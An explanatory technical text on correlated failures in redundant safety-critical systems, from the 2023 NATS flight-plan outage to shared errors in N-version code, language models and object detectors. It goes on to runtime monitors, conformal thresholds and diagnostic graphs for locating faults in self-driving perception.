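NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, uses an automatic system to extract the UK part of each flight plan for its controllers. At 08:32 on a busy bank holiday, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the failure that followed.

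The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore computed a route that left the UK before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive bad data.

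The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. The resulting flight restrictions and delays affected over 700,000 people.

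The timeline from NATS shows how long it took to find the cause:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop |
| 08:59 | Engineers try restarting the software |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 | A specialist arrives to restart the whole system |
| 12:26 | The team requests more detailed logs |
| 12:39 | The team contacts the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer has the faulty plan isolated |
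| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The restarts failed because another system kept each plan in a queue until it received confirmation that processing was complete, and it sent the same plan again whenever the connection returned.

The two stops were strong evidence of a shared cause. If each system had independent failures once in 10,000 hours, the chance that the second would fail within 20 seconds of the first would be about 1 in 2 million. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, a shared cause would be about 90,000 times more likely than a coincidence. The engineers could therefore have examined the last input before restarting anything. They had time, because controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, although it was becoming less accurate. The team spent almost four hours on other steps before requesting the detailed logs, and isolated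 the plan 32 minutes after that.

A quarantine would have set the plan aside when the primary stopped, so that the backup could process the others. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected. The manufacturer added that losing a plan is dangerous because later messages may amend it. To address both concerns, the system could set aside one plan, alert staff to enter it by hand, and stop if the next plan also failed. Staff would normally have had enough time, since the system prepares data four hours before controllers need it. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup.

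### Separately written software

Another defence is to give the backup a different program, as NASA did with Orion's backup computer. Whether this would have prevented the other two failures depends on whether the defect came from the code or the specification. In the UK case, the design document described how to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the manufacturer missed that step when writing the code. A second team working from the same document might have included it. On Ariane, the specification required the shutdown and omitted the new trajectory, so a second team could have repeated the failure by following it.

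NATS uses different software in its radio and radar systems, but it considers a second program for flight plans too expensive to develop, integrate and assure.

Making programs fail independently is also hard. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating with the others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The program had to decide, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

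The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

Eckhardt and Lee had given a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the chance that a version fails on a particular input, the chance that two separately written versions both fail on a random input is

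average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Assuming independence gives only the first term. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and two versions each fail on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 25 inputs per million, but they actually fail together on 2,500 per million, a quarter of the hard inputs.

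In the 2026 repeat, AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code, replaced the students. Ron and colleagues used different combinations of agents, models and programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

Most of the faulty versions made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger. Using another programming language did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both versions had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The 200 tests were also too few to catch such a mistake reliably. A version that fails 419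 times in a million, a typical count here, has a 92 per cent chance of passing them all.

Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. But one bad version caused more than half of the single-version failures, and without it the single-version average is about 173. Voting worked well against that version's failures but poorly against the mistake that several versions shared. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, as one would expect if two members shared the mistake and outvoted the third.

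### Errors that trained models share

Engineers could back up a trained model with one that has a different design or training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of over 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched about 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing both models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while increasing the fraction they share.

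Comparing models with random choice overstates how much their failures are linked, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to the same questions. They also measured how much structure two models' writing shares by testing how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the shared failure above chance, but the overall correlation between similarity and shared failure was weak, and even the least similar pairs scored above chance.

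Object detectors are closer to what a car needs. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven of them on images from a driving simulator and counted missed objects and false detections. For each pair of detectors, one can calculate from their results the share of one detector's errors that the other also makes, averaged over the two.

| Pair | Errors of one that the other shares |
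|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 30 cm apart | 80% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from the same family | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, of different designs | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD, of different designs | 36% |

These percentages correspond to the beta factor. FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors of these pairs. But even with perfect coverage, a backup that shares 36 per cent of the original's errors can reduce them by a factor of at most 2.8, compared with 20 in the hardware example. The percentages come from one simulated town and would differ on real roads.

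Other image tasks show similar overlaps. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten models that classify the ground in images recorded at many wavelengths. It reports that 30 per cent of the pixels misclassified by at least one model were misclassified by seven or more. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), every model misclassified the same 823 images of skin, when at most about three would be expected by chance. Some of these images may be inherently ambiguous, and for those, another model trained on similar images would not help.

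When two models make different errors, the system still has to determine which one is right, and this can be difficult. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

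## Detecting faults in a learned component

Trained models share errors, so a system with a learned component needs ways to detect a wrong output besides comparing models. The methods that work depend on the kind of fault.

### Four kinds of fault

A functional insufficiency occurs when the network produces a wrong output although nothing is broken. The usual cause is an unfamiliar input, such as fog for a network trained on clear days, but networks also produce wrong outputs for some inputs that resemble their training data.

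Corrupted weights or arithmetic are closer to ordinary computer faults. Suppose a network stores a weight of 5 as the eight bits 00000101. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes 4, which rarely matters. The first bit sets the sign, so if it flips, the weight becomes −123. According to *BARE-AI* (2026), fewer than ten flipped bits can ruin a language model with a billion parameters, although the distribution of its weights still looks normal.

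The system may also run the wrong version of the model or prepare its input incorrectly. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) describes faults that occur when engineers move a vision model from one system to another, such as weights stored in the wrong order or outputs on a different scale. If the model takes color values in red, green, blue order but receives them in reverse, it processes a red brake light as blue. Some of these faults reduce accuracy by only a few points, so they are easy to overlook.

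Finally, an attacker can craft an input that makes the network fail. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, mention invisible changes to an image, and printed patches and 3D-printed objects placed in the scene.

Two ordinary self-tests catch some of these faults. A checksum, a number computed from all the stored weights, changes if a weight changes. A known-answer test runs the model on a stored image and compares the output with the correct one.

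| Fault | Checksum of the weights | Known-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Misses it | Misses it |
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Detects it | Detects it if the test output changes |
| Permanent arithmetic fault | Misses it | Usually detects it |
| Wrong model version | Detects it | Usually detects it |
| Wrong preprocessing | Misses it | Detects it if the test image goes through the preprocessing |
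| Crafted input | Misses it | Misses it |

Both tests need reference values from the developer's original model. If engineers compute the checksum only after converting a model wrongly, it will match every time despite the error.

A bit can also flip between two checks. *SANAI* (2026) describes check bits embedded in the weights, which let the hardware test each block of weights as it reads it. With no faults injected, the method raised no false flags on 100 images. When one bit per block was flipped, one setting detected every flip in the highest bit below the sign and half of those in the next bit, but at most about a fifth of flips in the sign bit, which change a weight the most. Another setting covered the sign bit but roughly halved detection in the other two bits.

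### Novelty scores

Detecting unfamiliar and crafted inputs requires a monitor that works on live data.

A novelty monitor measures how much an input differs from the training data. It takes either the input or the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. It produces a score or a decision to accept or reject the input.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests both versions on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The input monitor computes four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The activation monitor stores the ranges of activations from correct detections in training. For example, if an activation always lay between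 0.2 and 3.1, the monitor rejects an image that produces a value of 5. A third monitor checks only whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for which engineers designed the system.

The network was wrong on 20 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway.

| Monitor | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected |
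|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The checks on operating limits and image properties did hardly better than rejecting images at random. The activation monitor was more than twice as likely to reject an image the component got wrong as one it got right, but it still missed four out of five errors.

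The image-property monitor did better on corrupted images, which it is meant to detect. It rejected almost every image with added noise. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the activation monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors.

Missed objects are especially hard for a novelty monitor to catch. A monitor that examines the activations behind each detection has nothing to examine when the network misses an object. *TRIM* (2026) points out that using the network's own confidence score as a monitor has the same problem. That score can also be high when a detection is wrong.

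### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble monitor runs several models on the same scene and measures how much their outputs differ. If three models place a pedestrian at 12.1, 12.3 and 18 metres, the spread is a warning even though the true distance is unknown. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), such a monitor detected inconsistencies between perception models of different designs. The test was qualitative, with no detection or false-alarm rates, and did not include the switch to a fallback.

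The monitor cannot detect errors that the models share. In a driving simulator, the object detectors FCOS and SSD shared 36 per cent of their errors, so disagreement between them could reveal at most about 64 per cent of the errors.

Disagreement can also be harmless. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compares two networks that estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The simulated aircraft still steered satisfactorily with either network, because the controller tolerated their errors.

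### Physical plausibility checks

A plausibility monitor compares the model's output with facts about the physical world and reports a violation if they conflict. If navigation data place an aircraft 1,000 metres from a runway 45 metres wide, the runway should span about 2.6 degrees of the camera's view, so a detected runway only 1 degree wide is probably wrong. Other checks follow objects over time and would flag, for example, a car 20 metres ahead that vanishes within a tenth of a second.

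Engineers can write and verify such rules without knowing how the network works. But each rule covers only the errors its designer thought of, and a false report of an empty road still passes. The monitor also depends on its reference data, so it may reject a correct detection if the navigation position is wrong.

### Monitors of the effect on the task

A task monitor checks what is happening to the machine instead of judging the model's output. Nesti and colleagues built two. One protects a pendulum that a small neural network balances upright by moving a motor-driven arm. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into an instability index:

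index = xᵀPx,

where x is the list of angles and speeds, measured from the balanced position, and P is a table of weightings. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and still. While it is below 1, a simple backup controller should be able to recover the pendulum. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

To test this limit, the researchers simulated the backup from points on the boundary while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5 per cent, and the backup never failed. The monitor checks only the present state, so a single very bad command could in principle carry the pendulum too far before the next check, though this never happened in their experiments.

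The other monitor protects a wheeled rover in a corridor. It uses a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and reduces each scan to the distances straight ahead and at 45 degrees to the left and right. Short distances put the rover in one of three danger zones. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they describe individual runs, too few to establish an error rate. The rover's neural network uses the same lidar distances as the monitor, so a lidar fault could cause errors in both.

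Traffic is harder to monitor because danger depends on what other drivers do. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared four monitors on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator:

- Time-to-collision divides the gap to another vehicle by the closing speed. A gap of 30 metres that shrinks by 10 metres a second gives 3 seconds.
- Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for safe distances.
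- The novelty monitor is a network that learns to compress and rebuild Apollo's normal internal messages. A message that it rebuilds badly is unusual.
- The learned task monitor estimates the risk of a collision from recent messages, after training on runs with and without collisions.

Each monitor's threshold was set to give false alarms on 5 or 1 per cent of safe frames in a separate set of runs. Each monitor was then scored on how many frames it flagged in the last three seconds before a collision.

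| Monitor | Highway, 5% target | Highway, 1% target | Intersection, 5% target | Intersection, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0% | 0% | 35% | 9% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Novelty | 11% | 2% | 23% | 7% |
| Learned task monitor | 49% | 25% | 65% | 25% |

The learned task monitor did best but still missed half of the dangerous highway frames at the 5 per cent target. Further training on simulated runs that exposed its errors raised its detection rates at that target to 56 per cent on the highway and 75 per cent at the intersection. Its training and test runs came from the same two traffic situations, so it would probably do worse on real roads.

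### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Monitors that produce a score need a threshold, and the scores rarely follow a known distribution. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from how past scores rank by size, so engineers do not need to know the distribution.

Suppose engineers have 99 calibration scores from normal operation and want a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of 100 places among the old ones, from below the lowest to above the highest. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100. In general, with n scores and a target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

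k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Leaving out the "+ 1" matters when there are few scores. With 20 scores, the formula gives the 20th. Taking 95 per cent of 20 gives the 19th instead, which a new score exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

If each score comes from one frame, the 5 per cent limit on false alarms applies to each frame. Robotics researchers often use the highest score in each run instead, so that the limit applies to the whole run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that this keeps the chance of any false alarm during a successful run at or below the chosen level, provided that the runs are independent and come from the same conditions.

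*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its threshold on 19 successful runs per task. For a 5 per cent target, the formula sets the threshold at the largest of the 19 scores. A 5 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 runs, a 1 per cent guarantee needs at least 99, and a 0.1 per cent guarantee needs at least 999.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 19 runs in each set, about one set in ten gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 11 per cent.

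The guarantee does not cover missed faults. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the 5 per cent limit but detect only 5 per cent of faults. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) reverses the method by calibrating on examples of what the monitor should detect. The guarantee then limits missed detections but not false alarms.

### When conditions shift

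The argument from ranks fails if new scores come from different conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and sensor drift as causes of such differences. Suppose healthy scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives 5 per cent false alarms. If darker evenings raise every score by 0.5, the false alarm rate rises to 13 per cent, and if they raise every score by 1, it rises to 26 per cent.

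A threshold can miss its target false-alarm rate even when nothing has obviously changed. Cheng and colleagues chose their highway thresholds without conformal prediction, using about 10,000 frames from 25 runs. Their published results imply that the learned task monitor's false-alarm rates on the test runs were about 7 per cent against a target of 5 per cent, and about 1.9 per cent against a target of 1 per cent. Frames from the same run resemble one another, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 independent frames.

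Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold during operation:

α(k+1) = α(k) + γ(α − e(k)).

Here α is the target rate, α(k) is the rate used to set the threshold at step k, and γ is the step size. The term e(k) is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an exceedance lowers α(k) by 0.0095, which tends to raise the threshold. Each step without one raises α(k) by 0.0005. Nineteen steps without an exceedance therefore balance one exceedance, and the long-run exceedance rate settles at 1 in 20 even if conditions change.

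This rule treats a near miss and a crash alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, change that. Their controller predicts how close the machine will come to a safety limit and keeps a margin for errors in the prediction. They replace e(k) with

e(k) × (1 + βc(k)),

where c(k), between 0 and 1, is the severity of any violation of the limit and β sets how much severity counts. With β = 4 and c(k) = 0.5, a prediction error counts three times, so α(k) falls by 0.0295 and the margin grows faster. Wu and colleagues prove limits on the long-run frequency of violations and on their average cost. They report that both were lower in their experiments than with the standard rule.

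These methods recover an average over a long period, but they guarantee nothing about the next frame or the first minutes after a change. They also need prompt feedback. The controller can measure the true margin one step later, but a car gets no signal that it has just failed to detect a pedestrian. Adapting a novelty monitor to its own alarms would be risky, because a lasting fault would raise the threshold just as a change of weather does, and the alarms would fall back to 5 per cent of frames while the fault remained.

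### From frames to alarms per hour

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means 360 false alarms an hour. A persistence counter that requires three in a row would reduce this to

36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 an hour,

or one every 28 hours, if frames were independent. But a low sun, like the gust in the earlier example, can affect many frames in a row. If all false alarms came in bursts of ten, there would be 36 bursts an hour and every one would pass the counter. The true rate would then be a thousand times the calculated one.

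The counter helped little in Cheng and colleagues' highway runs. With the 5 per cent target, the learned task monitor raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 collision-free runs, and requiring three alarmed frames in a row reduced this only to 39. If alarms had been independent from frame to frame, at the measured rate of 7 per cent, about 6 or 7 runs would have had three in a row.

The monitor also raised an alarm in all 25 runs that ended in a collision, but this is weak evidence because most safe runs had alarms too. With the 1 per cent target and three frames in a row, it detected 16 of the 25 collisions and raised false alarms in 19 of the 50 safe runs. Early warnings need the same caution because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes, a detector that raises an instant alarm on every run has a short detection time but is useless.

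When dangerous errors are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a network makes one dangerous error in 100 hours and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them. If the monitor also raises 36 false alarms an hour, only about one alarm in 4,000 is real. Reducing the false alarms to 0.036 an hour raises that proportion to one in five.

A longer counter would filter out more of the bursts, but it would also delay failover. He and Schumann's monitor switches networks only after image quality has been poor for 10 seconds, which may be acceptable for an aircraft that taxis slowly. For a car's steering, waiting for even three frames may take too long. At 10 frames a second, the third frame arrives 200 milliseconds after the first, which is all the time the steering example allows for the entire failover.

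### Crafted inputs that evade the monitor

An attacker can try to fool the monitor as well as the model. Tiny changes to pixels hardly affect an image's brightness or the number of edges, so a monitor of image properties will probably accept them. Dario and colleagues therefore class such attacks as errors on familiar-looking inputs. An activation monitor is more likely to detect them, because the attack has to change the network's computation. But an attacker who knows the monitor can search for an input that causes a wrong output while keeping the score below the threshold. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such attacks to bypass ten published detectors. A high detection rate against attackers who ignore the monitor is therefore poor evidence that it will detect attacks designed to evade it. Conformal thresholds do not help, because their guarantee assumes inputs from normal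 operation, not ones chosen by an attacker.

A monitor is harder to evade if it uses a different sensor from the network's. A printed patch that fools a camera network does not change the distance that a lidar measures. Isolating the monitor also helps if the attacker has broken into the model's software. Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover's monitor, which ran in a separate software domain without internet access, limited the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course. The attack corrupted the network's output, so the experiment did not test crafted inputs.

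### What an alarm shows

An unusual input may be harmless. In the runway test, medium fog raised the network's error rate only from 20 to 26 per cent, yet the image-property monitor rejected 79 per cent of the foggy images, about three-quarters of which the network had read correctly. In tests by He and Schumann, dirt on the camera lens stopped one network from following the centre line only when it covered certain parts of the image. Engineers should therefore judge a monitor that triggers the backup by whether its alarms coincide with wrong outputs or danger to the machine, not just by how well it recognises unfamiliar images.

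Even when an alarm precedes a real failure, the model may not be the cause. The cardboard box triggered the rover's stop although the network was working correctly. Unusual activations can come from a dirty lens, a preprocessing mistake or a flipped bit in a weight. Cheng and colleagues' learned task monitor combines messages from perception, prediction, planning and control into a single risk score, which does not identify the faulty module.

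*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives similar examples from language models. A model's answer may be wrong because its provider has changed the model, because it relied on an outdated collection of documents, or because nobody added a check on the legal cases it cites. All three look like the same model error, but each needs a different repair.

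## Finding which learned component caused a failure

A self-driving car's perception system contains several learned components that use one another's results, so an error can spread from one to another. If the camera's neural network misses a pedestrian, the software that combines camera and lidar data may leave the pedestrian out too, and the car then fails to brake. Antonante and colleagues developed a method for locating wrong outputs while the car is driving. Engineers need further tests to find out which wrong output caused a collision, and they usually run these tests afterwards on recorded data.

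### Diagnostic graphs

The method starts with a list of the system's modules, such as a camera-based obstacle detector, and their outputs. Engineers then list the failure modes of each module and output, meaning the ways it can fail. For example, the obstacle detector may receive an image unlike its training data, and its output may omit an obstacle or put it in the wrong place. Engineers do not need to know how a module works inside, so the method can cover both neural networks and conventional programs.

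A diagnostic test checks one or more failure modes and returns a pass or a fail. Many tests compare two outputs, such as the obstacles that the camera and the lidar detect. A novelty monitor can also test a single module. The diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes it checks. It also includes relations that engineers know in advance, for example that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

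Suppose a car has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fusion module that combines their results into one list of obstacles. A pedestrian steps into the road. The lidar detects the pedestrian, the camera does not, and the fusion module follows the camera. Three tests compare the lists in pairs:

| Test | First list | Second list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Empty | Pedestrian | Fail |
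| Lidar and fusion | Pedestrian | Empty | Fail |
| Camera and fusion | Empty | Empty | Pass |

Here the lidar is right, and the camera and fusion module are both wrong. The fusion module gets its input from the camera, so their agreement is not independent evidence of a lidar fault, as it would be with three independent sensors.

### Three ways to infer the fault

The simplest method looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the test results. Let C, L and F be 1 if the camera, lidar or fusion output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each failed test means that at least one of its two outputs is wrong, so the computer minimises

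C + L + F, subject to C + L ≥ 1 and L + F ≥ 1.

The answer is L = 1 and the others 0, so the method wrongly identifies the lidar output as faulty. One failure explains both failed tests, while the true explanation needs two. The method works best when failures are rare and independent, because a single failure is then usually more likely than two.

A second method computes which combination of failures is most probable. It represents the diagnostic graph as a factor graph, in which each link between tests and failures has a probability. For each failure mode i, a test has a probability dᵢ of detecting the failure and a probability aᵢ of a false alarm. The chance that the test passes is then

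P(pass) = the product of (1 − dᵢ) over all active failures and (1 − aᵢ) over all inactive ones.

With d = 0.9 and a = 0.02, a comparison passes 96 per cent of the time if both outputs are correct, 10 per cent if one is wrong, and 1 per cent if both are wrong. The 1 per cent figure is unrealistic for detectors that tend to share errors, and designers can use a different formula for tests that compare such detectors.

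The method also uses how often each failure occurs. Suppose the camera is wrong in 5 per cent of similar scenes and the lidar in 1 per cent, and the fusion module follows the camera in half of all disagreements. If the tests themselves are reliable, the two main explanations have these probabilities:

- camera wrong, lidar right, fusion follows the camera: 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.0248;
- lidar wrong, camera right, fusion follows the camera: 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0048.

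There is therefore an 84 per cent probability that the camera is the faulty detector. This result depends on including the link between the camera and the fusion module. If engineers instead assumed that the fusion module made independent errors in 2 per cent of scenes, the same calculation would give a 90 per cent probability that the lidar was faulty.

A third method trains a graph neural network in which each test and each failure mode is a node. A test's node starts with the test's result, and a failure mode's node starts with how often that failure occurred in the training data. Every node then combines its numbers with those of its neighbours, and after several rounds of this the network classifies each failure mode as active or inactive. Engineers do not have to choose a formula for each test, but they need many labelled failures, and it is hard to check why the network made a particular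 classification.

### How many failures the tests can locate

Antonante and colleagues adapt a theorem about computers that test one another. Suppose each test compares two failure modes, always fails if exactly one is active, and may pass or fail if both are. With N failure modes in the graph, the tests can locate any combination of up to k active ones if all of the following hold:

- N is at least 2k + 1, the same limit as for redundant computers;
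- every failure mode takes part in at least k tests;
- for every whole number q from 0 to k − 1, any group of N − 2k + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

The last condition ensures that no group depends on too few outside comparisons. For example, with five outputs, one failure mode each, and k = 2, every output must share a test with at least one other output, and every pair must share tests with at least two outputs outside the pair. Comparing each output with its two neighbours in a ring meets all three conditions, so five tests are enough to locate two failures, whereas comparing every pair would take ten.

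The guarantee weakens as the tests become less reliable. For the graph in their driving experiment, the researchers calculate that the tests can locate up to five active failure modes if every test fails whenever something it checks is wrong, but only three if a test may pass only when everything it checks is wrong. If a test may pass when anything it checks is wrong, there is no guarantee. Their smallest-set method used this last assumption, so it had no guarantee in the experiment.

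### The Apollo experiment

The researchers tested the three methods on Baidu's Apollo software in a driving simulator. They monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion module. Each output could omit an obstacle or contain one that did not exist, place an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or give it the wrong class. The four outputs form six pairs, and each pair had three comparisons, for a total of 18 tests.

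The ten types of scene included an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road. The researchers varied the time of day and the weather and ran the tests every 0.3 seconds. They collected 1,650 samples and used 165 of them for the final evaluation.

The researchers also tried two simple rules. One flagged every failure mode that a failed test covered. The other ranked the modules from most to least reliable (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and, when two disagreed, flagged the lower-ranked one. Accuracy is the share of failure modes that a method correctly classified as active or inactive.

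| Method | Accuracy on outputs | Accuracy on modules |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything a failed test covers | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Flag the lower-ranked module | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Smallest set | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Probabilistic inference | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best graph neural network | 96.5% | 82.0% |

Probabilistic inference was the most accurate method for outputs, but a fixed ranking did better for modules. Accuracy overstates how well the methods find failures, because most failure modes are inactive at any moment and each inactive one that a method leaves unflagged counts as correct. When probabilistic inference reported a failure, it was right 85 per cent of the time, but it found only 67 per cent of the failures.

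The results also varied greatly between scenes. With a second kind of graph, which joined two consecutive time steps, probabilistic inference found 89 per cent of the wrong outputs in the overturned-truck scenes and 42 per cent at an intersection with a school bus. At the intersection, it found only 3 per cent of the module failures.

Probabilistic inference located failures well but was worse at detecting them than a simple rule that raised an alarm after any failed test. The rule was right about whether something was wrong in 89 per cent of samples, compared with 77 per cent for probabilistic inference, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A system could therefore use the rule to raise the alarm and the graph to locate the failure. Probabilistic inference took less than 4 milliseconds, so it would be fast enough for this.

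The accuracy figures may be too high for new scenes. The researchers divided the samples at random, so two samples recorded 0.3 seconds apart could end up in the training set and the test set. This also affects a statistical guarantee that they derive. With at least 95 per cent confidence, the expected number of mistakes per sample is at most

m + N√(ln 40 / 2W),

where m is the average number of mistakes on W independent samples and N is the number of failure modes. For the 12 output failure modes and 165 samples, probabilistic inference made 0.39 mistakes on average, and the formula gives a limit of 1.7. But the limit holds only for independent samples, which these were not.

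A separate scene tested how early the alarm came. A simulated deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it while the camera missed it. The first alarm came 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 metres a second, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

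The researchers labelled a module as faulty whenever its output was wrong, so the experiment did not test whether the method can find the cause of a failure. If the fusion module copied an error from the camera, both counted as faulty, although correcting the camera alone might have prevented the failure.

### Replaying the scene with one output corrected

Once a replay of the recorded scene reproduces the failure, engineers can look for its cause by replacing one module's output with the correct values, rerunning all the later modules, and checking whether the failure disappears.

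This applies the but-for definition of a cause: an error caused the failure if the failure would not have happened but for that error. In the example with the pedestrian, the replays would give these results:

| Output replaced with the truth | Fused list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Empty | Collision |
| Lidar | Empty | Collision |
| Camera | Pedestrian | No collision |
| Fusion | Pedestrian | No collision |

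The camera's error and the fusion module's error both meet the definition. But correcting the fused list removes the effect of every earlier error, so it gives little information about the fusion module. The camera replay is more useful because it shows that the fusion module works when it receives correct inputs. The module's specification determines whether it should also have handled a wrong camera output. If the specification requires it to keep every nearby obstacle that the lidar detects, the fusion module was faulty as well.

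A simulator can supply the true positions of all obstacles. For a recording from the road, people can label the obstacles, or slower software can locate them using both earlier and later images. The corrected output should arrive with the same delay as the original. If the camera normally takes 100 milliseconds but the corrected output arrives immediately, the replay removes the delay as well as the error, and engineers cannot tell which one caused the failure.

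When ground truth is unavailable, engineers can replace one module's output with another's, such as the camera's detected obstacles with the lidar's. If the collision no longer occurs, the difference between the two outputs contributed to it. If it does, the camera may still be at fault, because the lidar may have made the same error.

### When correcting one output is not enough

The but-for test can miss a cause when two errors are each enough to produce the failure. Suppose the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian. The result of the replays depends on how the fusion module combines their outputs:

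| Outputs corrected | Fusion requires both detectors | Fusion accepts either detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | Collision | Collision |
| Camera | Collision | No collision |
| Lidar | Collision | No collision |
| Both | No collision | No collision |

If both detectors miss an obstacle and the fusion module requires both to report it, correcting one error does not prevent the collision, so neither error meets the but-for definition, although together they explain the collision. If the module accepts a report from either detector, correcting either error prevents the collision, so each error meets the definition.

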